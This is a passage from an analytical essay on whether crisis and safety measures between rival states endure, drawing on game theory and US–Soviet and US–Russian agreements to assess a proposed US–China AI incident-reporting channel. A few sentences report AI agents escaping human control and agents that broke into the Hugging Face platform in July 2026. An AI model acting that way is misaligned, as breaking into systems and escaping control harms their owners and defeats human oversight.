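Gray has a stronger case if the claim is only that such measures won't end the competition. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, gives a reason that doesn't depend on misunderstanding. In his model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and the better-armed state also does better in their disputes. They can agree to arm less, but only up to the point where one of them would be tempted to attack. Arming to deter makes peace less rewarding, so attack becomes more tempting, and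 each must arm still more to deter it. A telephone line would not slow this arms race, because the states already understand each other well enough. It might still prevent an accident, which is the only purpose of limited safety cooperation.

### Whether survival only shows shallowness

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against taking comfort when a measure between rivals lasts. Other scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties, although violators are seldom punished, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues answered that states choose which treaties to sign. If most treaties require little more than the signatories would have done anyway, high compliance is to be expected and does not show that states would keep a more demanding promise.

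In the warnings example, again leaving relative gains aside, governments can sustain an exchange of warnings that cost c each only if their discount factor is at least (c − 8)/8. Two governments with a discount factor of 0.45 can therefore sustain warnings that cost up to 11.6. Their negotiators know this and write rules that keep the cost at 11 or below, so both sides comply perfectly for decades. If an observer relies on that record to recommend a treaty with warnings that cost 14, the treaty will collapse, because it needs a discount factor of 0.75.

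Downs and his colleagues therefore argue that deeper cooperation requires stronger enforcement: the more a state could gain by cheating, the more it must stand to lose. An incident channel provides little enforcement of its own, because the worst that one side can do within it is to stop sending warnings. If a state would gain more by cheating than it would lose without those warnings, the punishment would have to come from somewhere else, such as trade.

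They were answering, among others, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had made the opposite case in *On Compliance* (1993). The Chayeses argued that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments can't constantly recalculate whether each rule benefits them, so officials follow the rules unless someone gives them a strong reason not to. States also help write the rules they accept, and most feel some obligation to keep a promise. When they fall short, the cause is usually vague wording, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change things at home, and less often deliberate cheating. The Chayeses therefore considered punishment a poor remedy and thought it more useful to clarify the rules, share information and build up the capacity to comply.

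A shallow agreement may create an office, a budget and a habit, so a state that would have dropped the measure in its first year may find it awkward to drop in its tenth. This partly answers the objection that such agreements are shallow. A shallow agreement can also be useful if it settles whom to call in an emergency, since two governments that both want to warn each other may otherwise fail to do so.

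But the Chayeses' explanation is most convincing for rules that nobody has much reason to break. When a government would give away a military secret by complying, habit and a sense of obligation have to be strong to make it comply, and Downs and his colleagues were right to ask for evidence from such cases.

An AI incident channel could fail in either way. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. If China hears nothing about an accident because the company never told Washington, the Chayeses' explanation fits better, and the remedy is a reporting law. If Washington knew and kept quiet, the explanation given by Downs and his colleagues fits better. China would not be able to tell from the silence which had happened.

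### Trust before guardrails

Chinese officials have raised a different objection, that safety measures may make the rival more dangerous. They have compared crisis mechanisms to a seat belt for a reckless driver, who feels safer and so drives faster. The driver stands for the American navy, which sends ships and aircraft close to China's coast against China's wishes.

In June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Asked about such encounters at a security conference in Singapore soon afterwards, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said the best way to prevent them was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. Three months earlier Qin Gang, then the foreign minister, had told reporters that no number of guardrails would prevent a derailment if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path. He complained that by guardrails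 Washington meant that China should not answer back when attacked.

The logic is sound but incomplete. Suppose a patrol leads to a clash with probability 0.10 without a hotline and 0.02 with one, and that China loses 100 from a clash and 4 from every patrol, whether or not there is a clash. With one patrol per period, China's expected loss is 10 + 4 = 14 without a hotline and 2 + 4 = 6 with one, so it gains from the hotline. But if the hotline makes the Americans confident enough to send three patrols, China's expected loss is 3 × 6 = 18, which is worse than having no hotline. If China didn't mind the patrols themselves, the Americans would have to send more than five per period before the hotline left it worse off.

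So the argument depends on how much bolder the measure makes the other side, which is an empirical question. The argument applies poorly to AI accidents. An American laboratory does not let an agent escape in order to put pressure on China. Laboratories race because of their competitors and investors, so a Chinese official's promise to answer a crisis call is unlikely to make an American laboratory take more risks.

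Another Chinese argument, that political trust must come first and technical guardrails can follow, transfers better. When the American climate envoy John Kerry visited in September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him that climate cooperation could not stay an oasis if the relationship around it was a desert. Gray also held that the political relationship sets the limit on what technical measures can do, but he concluded that such measures were futile, while Beijing concludes that Washington should change its policy.

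That second inference makes it hard to tell whether the argument is sincere. A government may refuse guardrails when relations are bad because it really thinks they are useless without trust, or because it knows its rival wants them and hopes to win concessions in return. China's decision to cut off several military channels in 2022 is consistent with either motive. Schelling would also have objected that a hotline is most useful to governments that distrust each other.

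Beijing has not always waited for trust before making agreements. In November 2024, with relations still poor, China and the United States agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described this to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal." Downs and his colleagues would call the promise shallow if neither side had been planning to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. In that case, Beijing could make it without trusting Washington.

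### Suspicion on both sides

Sullivan also said that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap." At the Geneva talks earlier in 2024, they quickly moved the discussion from runaway AI to American export controls.

American officials have a similar suspicion. They point to China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity talks, which they now believe left American companies at a disadvantage. In their account, Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions to compensate. If each side sees the other's safety proposals as bids for advantage, even a fair measure loses credibility because a rival proposed it.

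Bessent would rather rely on the American lead in AI, and called the country's laboratories "our shield" in remarks reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*. That lead may well help against a Chinese cyberattack, but it does not protect against an American system that escapes human control. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models from OpenAI, an American company.

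The lead may even undermine the exchange of warnings, since the country with the most advanced systems will probably have more of the early accidents. Suppose the United States has three incidents for every Chinese one, and a country loses 12 by giving a warning. If both sides always warn, the United States has a net loss of 4 on each of its own three incidents and saves 8 from China's single warning. Compared with neither side warning, the United States ends up 4 worse off and China 20 better off. No American government would keep such a promise for long, however patient it was, even if it did not care about relative gains. If a country lost only 3 by giving a warning, the same ratio of incidents would leave the United States 23 better off and China 29.

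## The view that the design of the measure decides

At the unequal accident rates just described, the United States would abandon an exchange of burdensome warnings but keep an exchange of easy ones, although its rivalry with China would be the same in both cases. People who hold the third view build on differences like this and expect the same two rivals to keep one measure and lose another because negotiators designed them differently.

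The nuclear test ban of 1963 fits this view. By that summer the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. American senators demanded inspections on Soviet soil, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was sure the inspectors would spy. "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," he told the American envoy Averell Harriman. The two governments settled for a narrower ban that left out underground tests. Each could detect a test in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, and could respond by resuming its own tests.

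This reading of the test ban comes from *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998). The case is suggestive, but the narrower ban may have succeeded either because it was easy to check or because it demanded less, since both sides could go on improving their weapons through underground tests.

### Agreeing on terms and keeping to them

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the terms of a measure are already set, and each side chooses only whether to keep or break them. Fearon adds an earlier stage in which the two sides bargain over the terms. They have to bargain because negotiators can write almost any measure in several ways, and the two sides usually prefer different versions.

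For the later stage, Fearon's condition amounts to the threshold derived earlier, except that δ now covers the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond. Good monitoring shortens that time, so it can make up for a government's impatience. The threshold for the burdensome warnings was 0.5, so a government that values next year at 0.4 of this year will cheat if its rival needs a year to notice and respond. If the rival needs six months, δ is √0.4, or about 0.63, and the same government will keep to the measure.

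Lopsided terms are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse deal loses less by cheating. They are harder still to enforce against a state that could manage well without any agreement.

A longer future helps at this stage but does harm at the earlier one. In Fearon's example, there are two possible versions of an agreement, and each side prefers a different one. Compared with no agreement, each side gains 6 a year from the version it prefers and 5 a year from the other. Each side can hold out in the hope that the other gives way.

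With a discount rate of 10% a year, an extra 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. A side loses 5 a year by holding out, so waiting is worthwhile only if the rival gives way at a rate of at least 5/10 = 0.5 a year. In the equilibrium that Fearon studies, each side gives way at exactly that rate, which leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. The combined rate is 1 a year, so the average wait is one year and the chance of a deal within the first year is 63%.

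More patience would help the two governments keep an agreement, but it also makes them slower to reach one. With a discount rate of 2%, the better deal is worth 50 today, while a year of waiting still means a loss of 5, so each side gives way at a rate of only 0.1 a year. The average wait rises to five years, and the chance of a deal in the first year falls to 18%.

These are the longest delays possible in the model, and in other equilibria one side may concede at once. The model also has only two versions of the deal. Fearon admits that if the sides can offer compromises, bargaining theory gives no clear answer on whether patience causes delay.

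Fearon finds some support for his theory in the early Cold War. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, argued in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Dulles was holding out for better terms, even though the race was expensive for both sides. Fearon offers this as a sketch of how the theory might apply, and says a proper test would be difficult because how much a government discounts the future is hard to measure.

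One remedy is to make the terms temporary. If the two sides will reopen them after five years, the better version is worth at most 5, and holding out for a single year uses up that whole gain. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, gives another reason. Governments often don't know how an agreement will divide the gains. Two countries signing an accident agreement, for example, may not know which will have more accidents. In her model, they learn this from experience under the agreement and then renegotiate. The less they know at the start, the more reason they have to limit the agreement's duration. Renegotiation is less useful if outside events make it hard to tell how the agreement is working.

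Koremenos tests the idea on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years and was extended indefinitely by its members in 1995. A fixed term has a drawback, because cooperation weakens as a known end date approaches. A fixed term works best if both sides expect to renew the agreement and disagree only about its conditions.

### Mistakes and how long to retaliate

Trade between friendly states can rest on diffuse reciprocity, the expectation that partners will return good conduct in some form at some time. Rivals depend more on specific reciprocity, in which particular partners exchange things of equal value, such as a warning for a warning. Each side then closely tracks what the other has done, so a mistake in tracking can do a lot of damage.

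Suppose one government always reports honestly, but in 5% of periods its rival misreads the report as concealment. If a single false alarm sets off permanent retaliation, the measure lasts 1/0.05 = 20 periods on average, and the chance that it gets past the fourteenth is less than half. It can end this way even though neither government has cheated and both may still want it.

A limited suspension can deter cheating without this result. With the payoffs for burdensome warnings (T = 8, R = 4, P = 0), a cheat gains T − R = 4 at once and loses R − P = 4 in each suspended period. A suspension of n periods therefore deters if

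δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping the measure for one period is too weak a response, because 0.9 is below 1. Stopping it for two periods is enough, because 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The measure now runs for 20 periods on average before a misreading, stops for two and starts again, so it is in use about 91% of the time.

The two-period rule depends on these numbers. If the temptation T rises to 12, the right-hand side becomes 2 and the suspension has to last three periods. It also has to last three periods if the victim discovers the breach one period late. Negotiators who want a short suspension therefore need fast detection and a measure that isn't too tempting to break.

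Suspending an exchange of warnings is also dangerous in itself. If each side has one incident per period, a two-period suspension means four incidents happen without a warning. At the clash probabilities used earlier, 0.10 without a warning and 0.02 with one, the chance of at least one clash across the four rises from 8% to 34%. The two sides would do better to suspend something else they both value, such as technical exchanges, and leave the emergency line open.

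### What computer tournaments found

Tit for tat avoids permanent retaliation but handles errors badly. If one side fails to send a warning by mistake, the other stays silent in the next period, the first stays silent in the period after that, and they continue to alternate. With these payoffs, each side alternates between 8 and −4, averaging 2 instead of 4. A second mistake can leave both sides silent permanently.

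In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared ways to deal with noise, meaning random errors in carrying out a choice. They used tournaments, simulations of strategies spreading through a population, and theoretical analysis. A generous version of tit for tat, which leaves some breaches unpunished, did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, a contrite version did even better at quickly restoring cooperation. A contrite player that breaks the rules by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without hitting back. A third strategy, Pavlov, which switches its choice whenever the last payoff was low, did not perform reliably.

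Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found in *The logic of contrition* that contrite tit for tat overcomes errors in carrying out a choice but is vulnerable to errors in perception. Contrition requires the offender to know that it has offended. A navy may know that its ship has strayed off course, but a government does not know that its rival has misread an honest report. When the rival retaliates, the government sees the retaliation as unprovoked, and each side waits for the other to make amends.

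Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, ran an evolutionary tournament for this harder case, in which the two sides disagree about who started the quarrel. Strategies that demanded atonement did worse than those that didn't. One successful strategy retaliates only after two apparent breaches in a row. Another retaliates after being exploited, but cooperates again after a round in which both sides punished each other.

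Their most elaborate rule, which shares the paper's title, also doesn't retaliate for a loss that came straight after an unfair gain. Suppose Beijing misreads an honest American report and withholds its next warning, and Washington withholds one in reply. Under this rule, Beijing treats the reply as offsetting its own unfair gain, and both resume their warnings without either having to accept the other's account of what happened.

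Herrera and Kydd compare this with relations between the United States and China after the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. The two governments never agreed on what had caused the uprising or whether the response was legitimate. They punished each other for a limited time and then resumed cooperation. The case shows that rivals can resume cooperation without an apology, but each government also had strong reasons of its own to restore relations, so the case is weak evidence about how much the pattern of retaliation mattered.

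### Escape clauses

Sometimes a government knowingly breaks a measure because keeping it has become temporarily unbearable. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied clauses that allow for this. A government facing a surge of political pressure may set its obligations aside for one period, provided that it visibly incurs a penalty. Its partners don't retaliate, partly because they may want the same relief later, and the government resumes cooperating in the next period.

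The size of the penalty matters most. Suppose that sending a warning usually lowers a government's payoff by 12, but that in one period out of ten each government has an accident it can't report without giving away a secret, and reporting it would lower its payoff by 60. The government then gains 52 by staying silent. Future cooperation is worth at most 4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 36, so even the threat of permanent retaliation doesn't persuade it to report the accident, and the measure ends.

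Under an escape clause, the government could declare that it is withholding this report and accept a penalty k. If k is below 4, both governments would use the clause every time, because withholding a report gains 4 even in an ordinary period. If k is too high, they won't use it at all. Allowing for the periods in which either side uses the clause, a government that stays can expect 3.6 − 0.1k per period. It prefers accepting the penalty to leaving for good as long as k ≤ 9 × (3.6 − 0.1k), which puts the upper limit at about 17. If k is between 4 and about 17, each government uses the clause only when it really needs it, and the measure survives.

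An escape clause's penalty discourages false excuses, so the rival doesn't have to verify them. This is useful when the excuse is secret. But the government must still admit that something has happened, so an escape clause won't help if the accident itself is secret.

Rosendorff and Milner also reply to Fearon, arguing that a side that can escape bad terms later has less reason to hold out for perfect terms now, especially if neither side knows which will need relief. They think renegotiating a whole agreement is more burdensome and more likely to fail than using an escape clause.

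The evidence for this view comes mostly from trade, where governments do seem to choose the less costly way out of a commitment. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, governments used the main escape clause, which obliged them to compensate exporters or face retaliation, only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used the less costly rules against dumping (the sale of imports below a fair price) more than 2,000 times after 1970.

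The lesson applies less clearly to security. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no clause allowing a temporary pause, although some allowed withdrawal after notice. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control, where the military often helps to negotiate. Another possible reason is that a temporary tariff is easier to reverse than a period of secret weapons-building. A missed accident report probably falls somewhere in between, since the rival can survive one missing report, though perhaps not the accident itself.

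### The choices that matter

People who think design decides tend to recommend the same few features for a safety measure between rivals.

- A narrow trigger obliges a government to report only a few clearly defined events. This lowers the burden of reporting. It also leaves less room for misreading, and if misreadings fall from 5% of periods to 1%, cooperation under permanent retaliation lasts 100 periods on average instead of 20.
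- Working-level ownership puts the measure in the hands of the officers or engineers who use it, as in the navy-to-navy reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They can clear up a mistake before a political leader has taken a public position on it. A measure with little publicity is also a less attractive thing to cut off in protest at something else.
- Scheduled meetings save either side from having to ask for one, which can look like weakness during a quarrel. They also limit how long a misunderstanding can last, and a side that stays away has to do so openly.
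- Frequent routine use makes silence easier to notice. If offices exchange test messages every week, each learns within days that the other has stopped answering. Staff also get practice in reading each other's messages.
- A short, fixed suspension punishes a breach and then ends on a known date, so that no leader has to make a conciliatory gesture to end it.
- A way back sets out how the two sides resume after a breach, without requiring either to admit guilt. It can include an escape clause or a date for renegotiating the terms.

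Some of these features work against each other. A trigger that covers only grave accidents may produce no real messages for years, so the two sides have to keep the line in use with routine tests. Working-level officials can protect a measure from politics in ordinary times, but they may lack the authority to answer in a crisis.

### Designs that states choose for themselves

States design their own agreements. Two governments with a lasting interest in a measure will probably design it carefully, while governments that mainly want publicity from a summit will sign something vague. If the carefully designed measure lasts longer, the governments' interest in it may have caused both the good design and the long life.

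Suppose that half of all pairs of rivals have a lasting interest in a measure. Whatever its design, a measure has a 90% chance of surviving a crisis if the pair has that interest and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that 80% of the interested pairs choose a careful design, compared with 20% of the others. An observer will then find that 78% of carefully designed measures survive and only 42% of careless ones do, so design will seem to have a large effect even though it has none in this example.

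The theories themselves give grounds for this objection. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments choose the penalty for escape and can set it high enough to rule escape out. Fearon points out that governments don't bargain seriously over measures they expect to be unenforceable, so the agreements available for study come mostly from cases where enforcement already looked possible. He adds that if enforcement problems had kept the superpowers from deeper arms control, their leaders should have been eager to solve them. Yet Dulles supported the "Open Skies" plan for aerial inspection in 1955 mainly to relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States pursued a race it was winning, so better drafting would not have changed his mind about arms control.

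The example of misread reports partly answers the objection. Both governments want the measure throughout, yet permanent retaliation ends it and a two-period suspension doesn't. A lasting interest in the measure therefore isn't enough if the design turns every mistake into a permanent break. But the example is a calculation, and it assumes that both governments keep wanting the measure, which is the point in dispute. A single crisis that affected several measures between the same two rivals would be better evidence, provided that the surviving measures weren't simply the less demanding ones.

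## Which US–Soviet and US–Russian measures survived crises

Two invasions have each strained several agreements between Washington and Moscow at once. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, the two governments had a hotline, an agreement on nuclear accidents, rules of conduct for their navies and a newly signed treaty limiting strategic weapons. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they still had the first three, plus two risk reduction centers, an agreement on missile launches and New START. In each crisis, all the measures were under the same political strain, so differences in what happened to them must come from what each required, how it was designed or how much each side wanted it.

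### The hotline in two Middle East wars

The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link, so leaders exchanged written text instead of speaking. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a transatlantic cable and a radio circuit. The two governments added satellite circuits in 1971. Neither side is obliged to send anything.

Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Soviet vessels were watching the American carriers, and an unexplained launch could have looked like the start of an intervention. The message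 revealed nothing that Moscow would not have seen for itself. It resembles the easy warning in the earlier example, which a government sends to protect itself.

Two days later, Kosygin used the same hotline to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

In the October war of 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The next evening he warned, in a letter sent through the Soviet embassy, that he might send troops to Egypt unilaterally. American officials raised the alert level of their forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. The hotline was working, but they did not explain the move to Moscow because they wanted Soviet intelligence to notice it, and a reassuring message would have spoiled the effect. This fits Jervis's point that governments sometimes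 want their rival to stay nervous.

The hotline also outlived the invasion of Afghanistan. In July 1984, when relations were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban crisis, the two governments agreed to add facsimile equipment to it. This fits the view that shared danger sustains cooperation, although the upgrade was a small thing to agree on.

### The agreement on nuclear accidents

The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* of September 1971, which the U.S. State Department reproduces in full. Each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation. Each must also notify the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems. The same duty applies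 to planned missile launches that will go beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

The first two duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the side that had the accident decides whether it could. The agreement has no end date. It doesn't set a format for reports, create an office to send them or schedule meetings, and the two sides consult only "as mutually agreed". By the standards of the previous section, it is a weak design with a narrow trigger.

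Two false alarms show how little the agreement could compel either side to do. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because a training program had got into the live system. Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain after the news came out. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. Moscow told Washington nothing, and the story became public only in the 1990s. A lawyer could argue that neither case fell under the agreement, because an internal fault is not an unidentified object or interference. But misreading either alarm could have started a war. Reporting them would have meant admitting to an enemy who might strike first that a warning system was unreliable.

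The Soviet Union was more open about accidents at sea. On 3 October 1986 the submarine K-219, which was carrying nuclear missiles, caught fire in the Atlantic near Bermuda, and it sank three days later. Moscow informed the Americans on the first day, and Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo that President Reagan had thanked them for the quick and open report (National Security Archive, 2016). When another Soviet submarine caught fire and sank in April 1989, Gorbachev sent brief messages to the Norwegian and British prime ministers and to President Bush (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

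The 1971 agreement probably didn't prompt either report. The National Security Archive connects the first one to the lessons of the Chernobyl disaster five months earlier, and Reagan and Gorbachev were due to meet in Reykjavik the following week. American forces were also almost certain to notice a submarine burning off Bermuda, so Moscow had little to gain by hiding it. In repeated-game terms, fast and certain detection had removed most of the temptation to conceal the accident. Both governments kept quiet about false alarms inside their warning centres, which the other side couldn't see. A failure inside an AI laboratory would usually be more like one of those false alarms, because it would be hard for a rival to detect.

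The 1971 agreement has therefore formally survived for 55 years, but it is closer to "in force but unused" than to "in use", so it supports the sceptics more than its age would suggest.

### Rules for warships

In the late 1960s American and Soviet crews harassed each other often and dangerously. Soviet destroyers twice scraped the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past the carrier *Essex*. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to agree on terms. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes the quick agreement to practical discussions that drew little political attention.

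The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated how US and Soviet crews behaved when they met, without limiting how many ships either navy could build or where on the high seas it could send them. A ship shadowing the other side had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not aim guns at the other side's ships, shine searchlights on their bridges or launch objects towards them. Pilots could not stage mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them, and a 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to nonmilitary ships. Under the agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also normally gives three to five days' notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft, naval attachés pass on complaints, and the two navies meet every year to review what has happened.

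The Soviet navy had a reason besides safety to value the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which argues against a similar deal with Beijing, points out that the US–Soviet agreement gave the Soviet navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which the Red Army lacked, and raised the navy's standing at home and abroad. A state may thus keep a safety measure partly for status. In principle, that could make the measure more durable, because a government that withdrew would also lose the status.

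The first severe test came within 17 months, during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. The US Sixth Fleet and a Soviet squadron that grew to more than 90 ships followed each other around the eastern Mediterranean with weapons ready to fire, but no collision or stray shot started a battle.

Relations at sea got worse again in the 1980s. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing all 269 people aboard, American and Soviet ships searched the same waters for wreckage, and the Americans complained that Soviet captains were cutting across their path. In March 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. After a Soviet sentry shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany, the Pentagon cut back the hospitality around the 1985 annual review of the agreement, and the navies postponed the meeting. They later resumed the reviews,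 and neither side withdrew from the agreement.

The agreement is usually credited with reducing serious incidents from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. These figures are rough because neither navy published a full series and deciding what counts as an incident takes judgement. In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in the title of an article. The naval historian David Winkler, who wrote a history of the agreement, spoke to both delegations at the fortieth annual review (Naval Historical Foundation, *Trust Began with a Lie*, 2016).

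The U.S. Naval Institute mentions gaps of several years between reviews before a meeting in Rhode Island in July 2017. But the reviews continued after Russia seized Crimea. In April 2016 Russian jets made mock attack runs on an American destroyer, the *Donald Cook*, in the Baltic. Less than two months later the two navies held a review in Moscow, according to the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. The pandemic prevented a review in 2020, and the next one took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). There is no public sign of another since the invasion of Ukraine.

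This measure is the strongest support for the design view. It had a narrow subject, working-level officials responsible for it and scheduled meetings, and it lasted through several crises. But good procedure did not stop behaviour that a government had ordered or chose to tolerate. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller.

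### The risk reduction centers and launch notices

After the war scares of 1983, American senators pressed for more than a hotline between leaders. Sam Nunn and John Warner had already started a working group, which wanted centers whose staff would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, keep in touch during an act of nuclear terrorism, and hold ongoing talks on each side's forces and doctrines.

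The agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in September 1987 was much narrower than the senators' plan. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe two offices, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, that send each other the notices required by other agreements. American critics suspected the Reagan administration of trimming the plan. But CIA reports from the talks show that the American side proposed several roles, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviet side insisted on a strictly nuclear one. The centers' role was therefore limited to what the Soviet government would accept.

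The most durable job of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, agreed in 1987, has been to pass on the 24-hour launch notices agreed in 1988. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The notices cover every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, whereas the 1971 agreement required notice only of launches going beyond a country's territory towards the other side.

The centers also test the line every two hours, so a failure on either end shows up the same day. Sending a routine message doesn't require a political decision.

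On 11 September 2001, American forces went to DEFCON 3, the same level as in 1973, and the attack knocked out the military link in the Pentagon. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction center to tell Moscow about the alert and add that it was "not directed at Russia", a message outside any treaty. The 1973 alert had been intended as a signal to the Soviet Union, but this time the United States wanted to prevent a misunderstanding. The 2001 case shows the value of a spare channel, but relations were fairly good at the time, so it is limited evidence that such measures survive rivalry.

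Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast it with the launch of a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. Norway had warned the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but for unknown reasons the warning never reached the officers who ran the early-warning system. They reported a possible attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume a notice through the Russian center would have reached the right people. If so, a warning that everyone involved wanted to work nearly failed because it was sent to the wrong office.

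The centers' figures for the Ukraine war are stronger evidence, because relations were hostile by then. New START required both sides to report on individual missiles and bombers, including when they moved. This fairly demanding exchange continued for about a year into the war, while Russia was threatening nuclear use and the United States was arming Ukraine. The American center sent 1,027 notices and received 677 in 2021, then sent 1,182 and received 891 in 2022, a 22% increase in the total.

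### Measures that broke

SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, capped each side's strategic launchers and would have required the Soviet Union to dismantle about 250 of them. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. This was an example of linkage, the practice of tying arms control to Soviet conduct elsewhere, which Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger had made a doctrine a decade earlier. The treaty might have failed anyway, since many senators opposed it before the invasion.

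Although SALT II never entered into force, both governments said they would keep to its main limits as long as the other did. Even Reagan, who had called the treaty fatally flawed, kept to them until 1986. By then his administration was accusing Moscow of violations, and that November the United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits. The Soviet Union never carried out the dismantling the treaty required, so the part of SALT II that survived the crisis mostly held both sides near what they already had.

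The Joint Data Exchange Center failed without any comparable crisis. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open it in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together and share early-warning data on missile launches. This would have directly addressed alarms like the one of 1995. The two countries' officers had already run a temporary version in Colorado over the new year, in case the date change to 2000 disrupted their computers. But the permanent center never opened. Negotiators argued for years over taxes and legal liability. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, attributes the failure of both the center and a related plan for fuller launch notices to disputes over missile defence and trust.

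This case is hard to explain on the shared-danger view. Both presidents had endorsed the measure, relations were better than they had been for most of the century, and the measure addressed the danger that both governments feared. It failed because neither government wanted it enough to settle the details, which shows that a measure can fail without a dramatic breach.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's whole territory at short notice. Its design included almost everything the third view recommends, including frequent flights, working-level crews and a standing commission for disputes. In 2019 the American center still handled 1,004 notices under the treaty. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia, and Russia followed in December 2021.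 Some American critics also made a relative-gains argument, which the treaty's careful procedures did not address. They argued that Russia got more out of the flights because the United States had better satellites and learned less from them.

### New START, piece by piece

New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped first, in 2020, because of the pandemic (Kacprzyk 2023, *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*). On 8 August 2022, Russia temporarily withdrew its sites from inspection under a clause of the treaty's protocol for exceptional cases (Russian Foreign Ministry 2022, *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction*).

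On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the whole New START treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, as Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia’s New START Suspension* points out. The same day, the Russian Foreign Ministry gave its reasons, which cover all three conditions on which a state might keep a measure. It accused Washington of breaking the treaty by removing more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count without letting Russia verify the change. It complained about American conduct elsewhere, above all in Ukraine. It also cited the balance of advantage, saying that sanctions had made it harder for Russian inspectors to work in America and that American missile defences were growing.

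Russia's terms for reversing the suspension are better evidence of which condition mattered most. The ministry asked for political will and "general de-escalation", and changing how bombers are counted would not have met those terms. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also read the suspension as tied to a demand that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. But Russia had a security reason too. It said that Ukraine, with American help, had attacked bases covered by the treaty, and a government whose bomber bases are under attack has less reason to admit inspectors or report where its bombers are.

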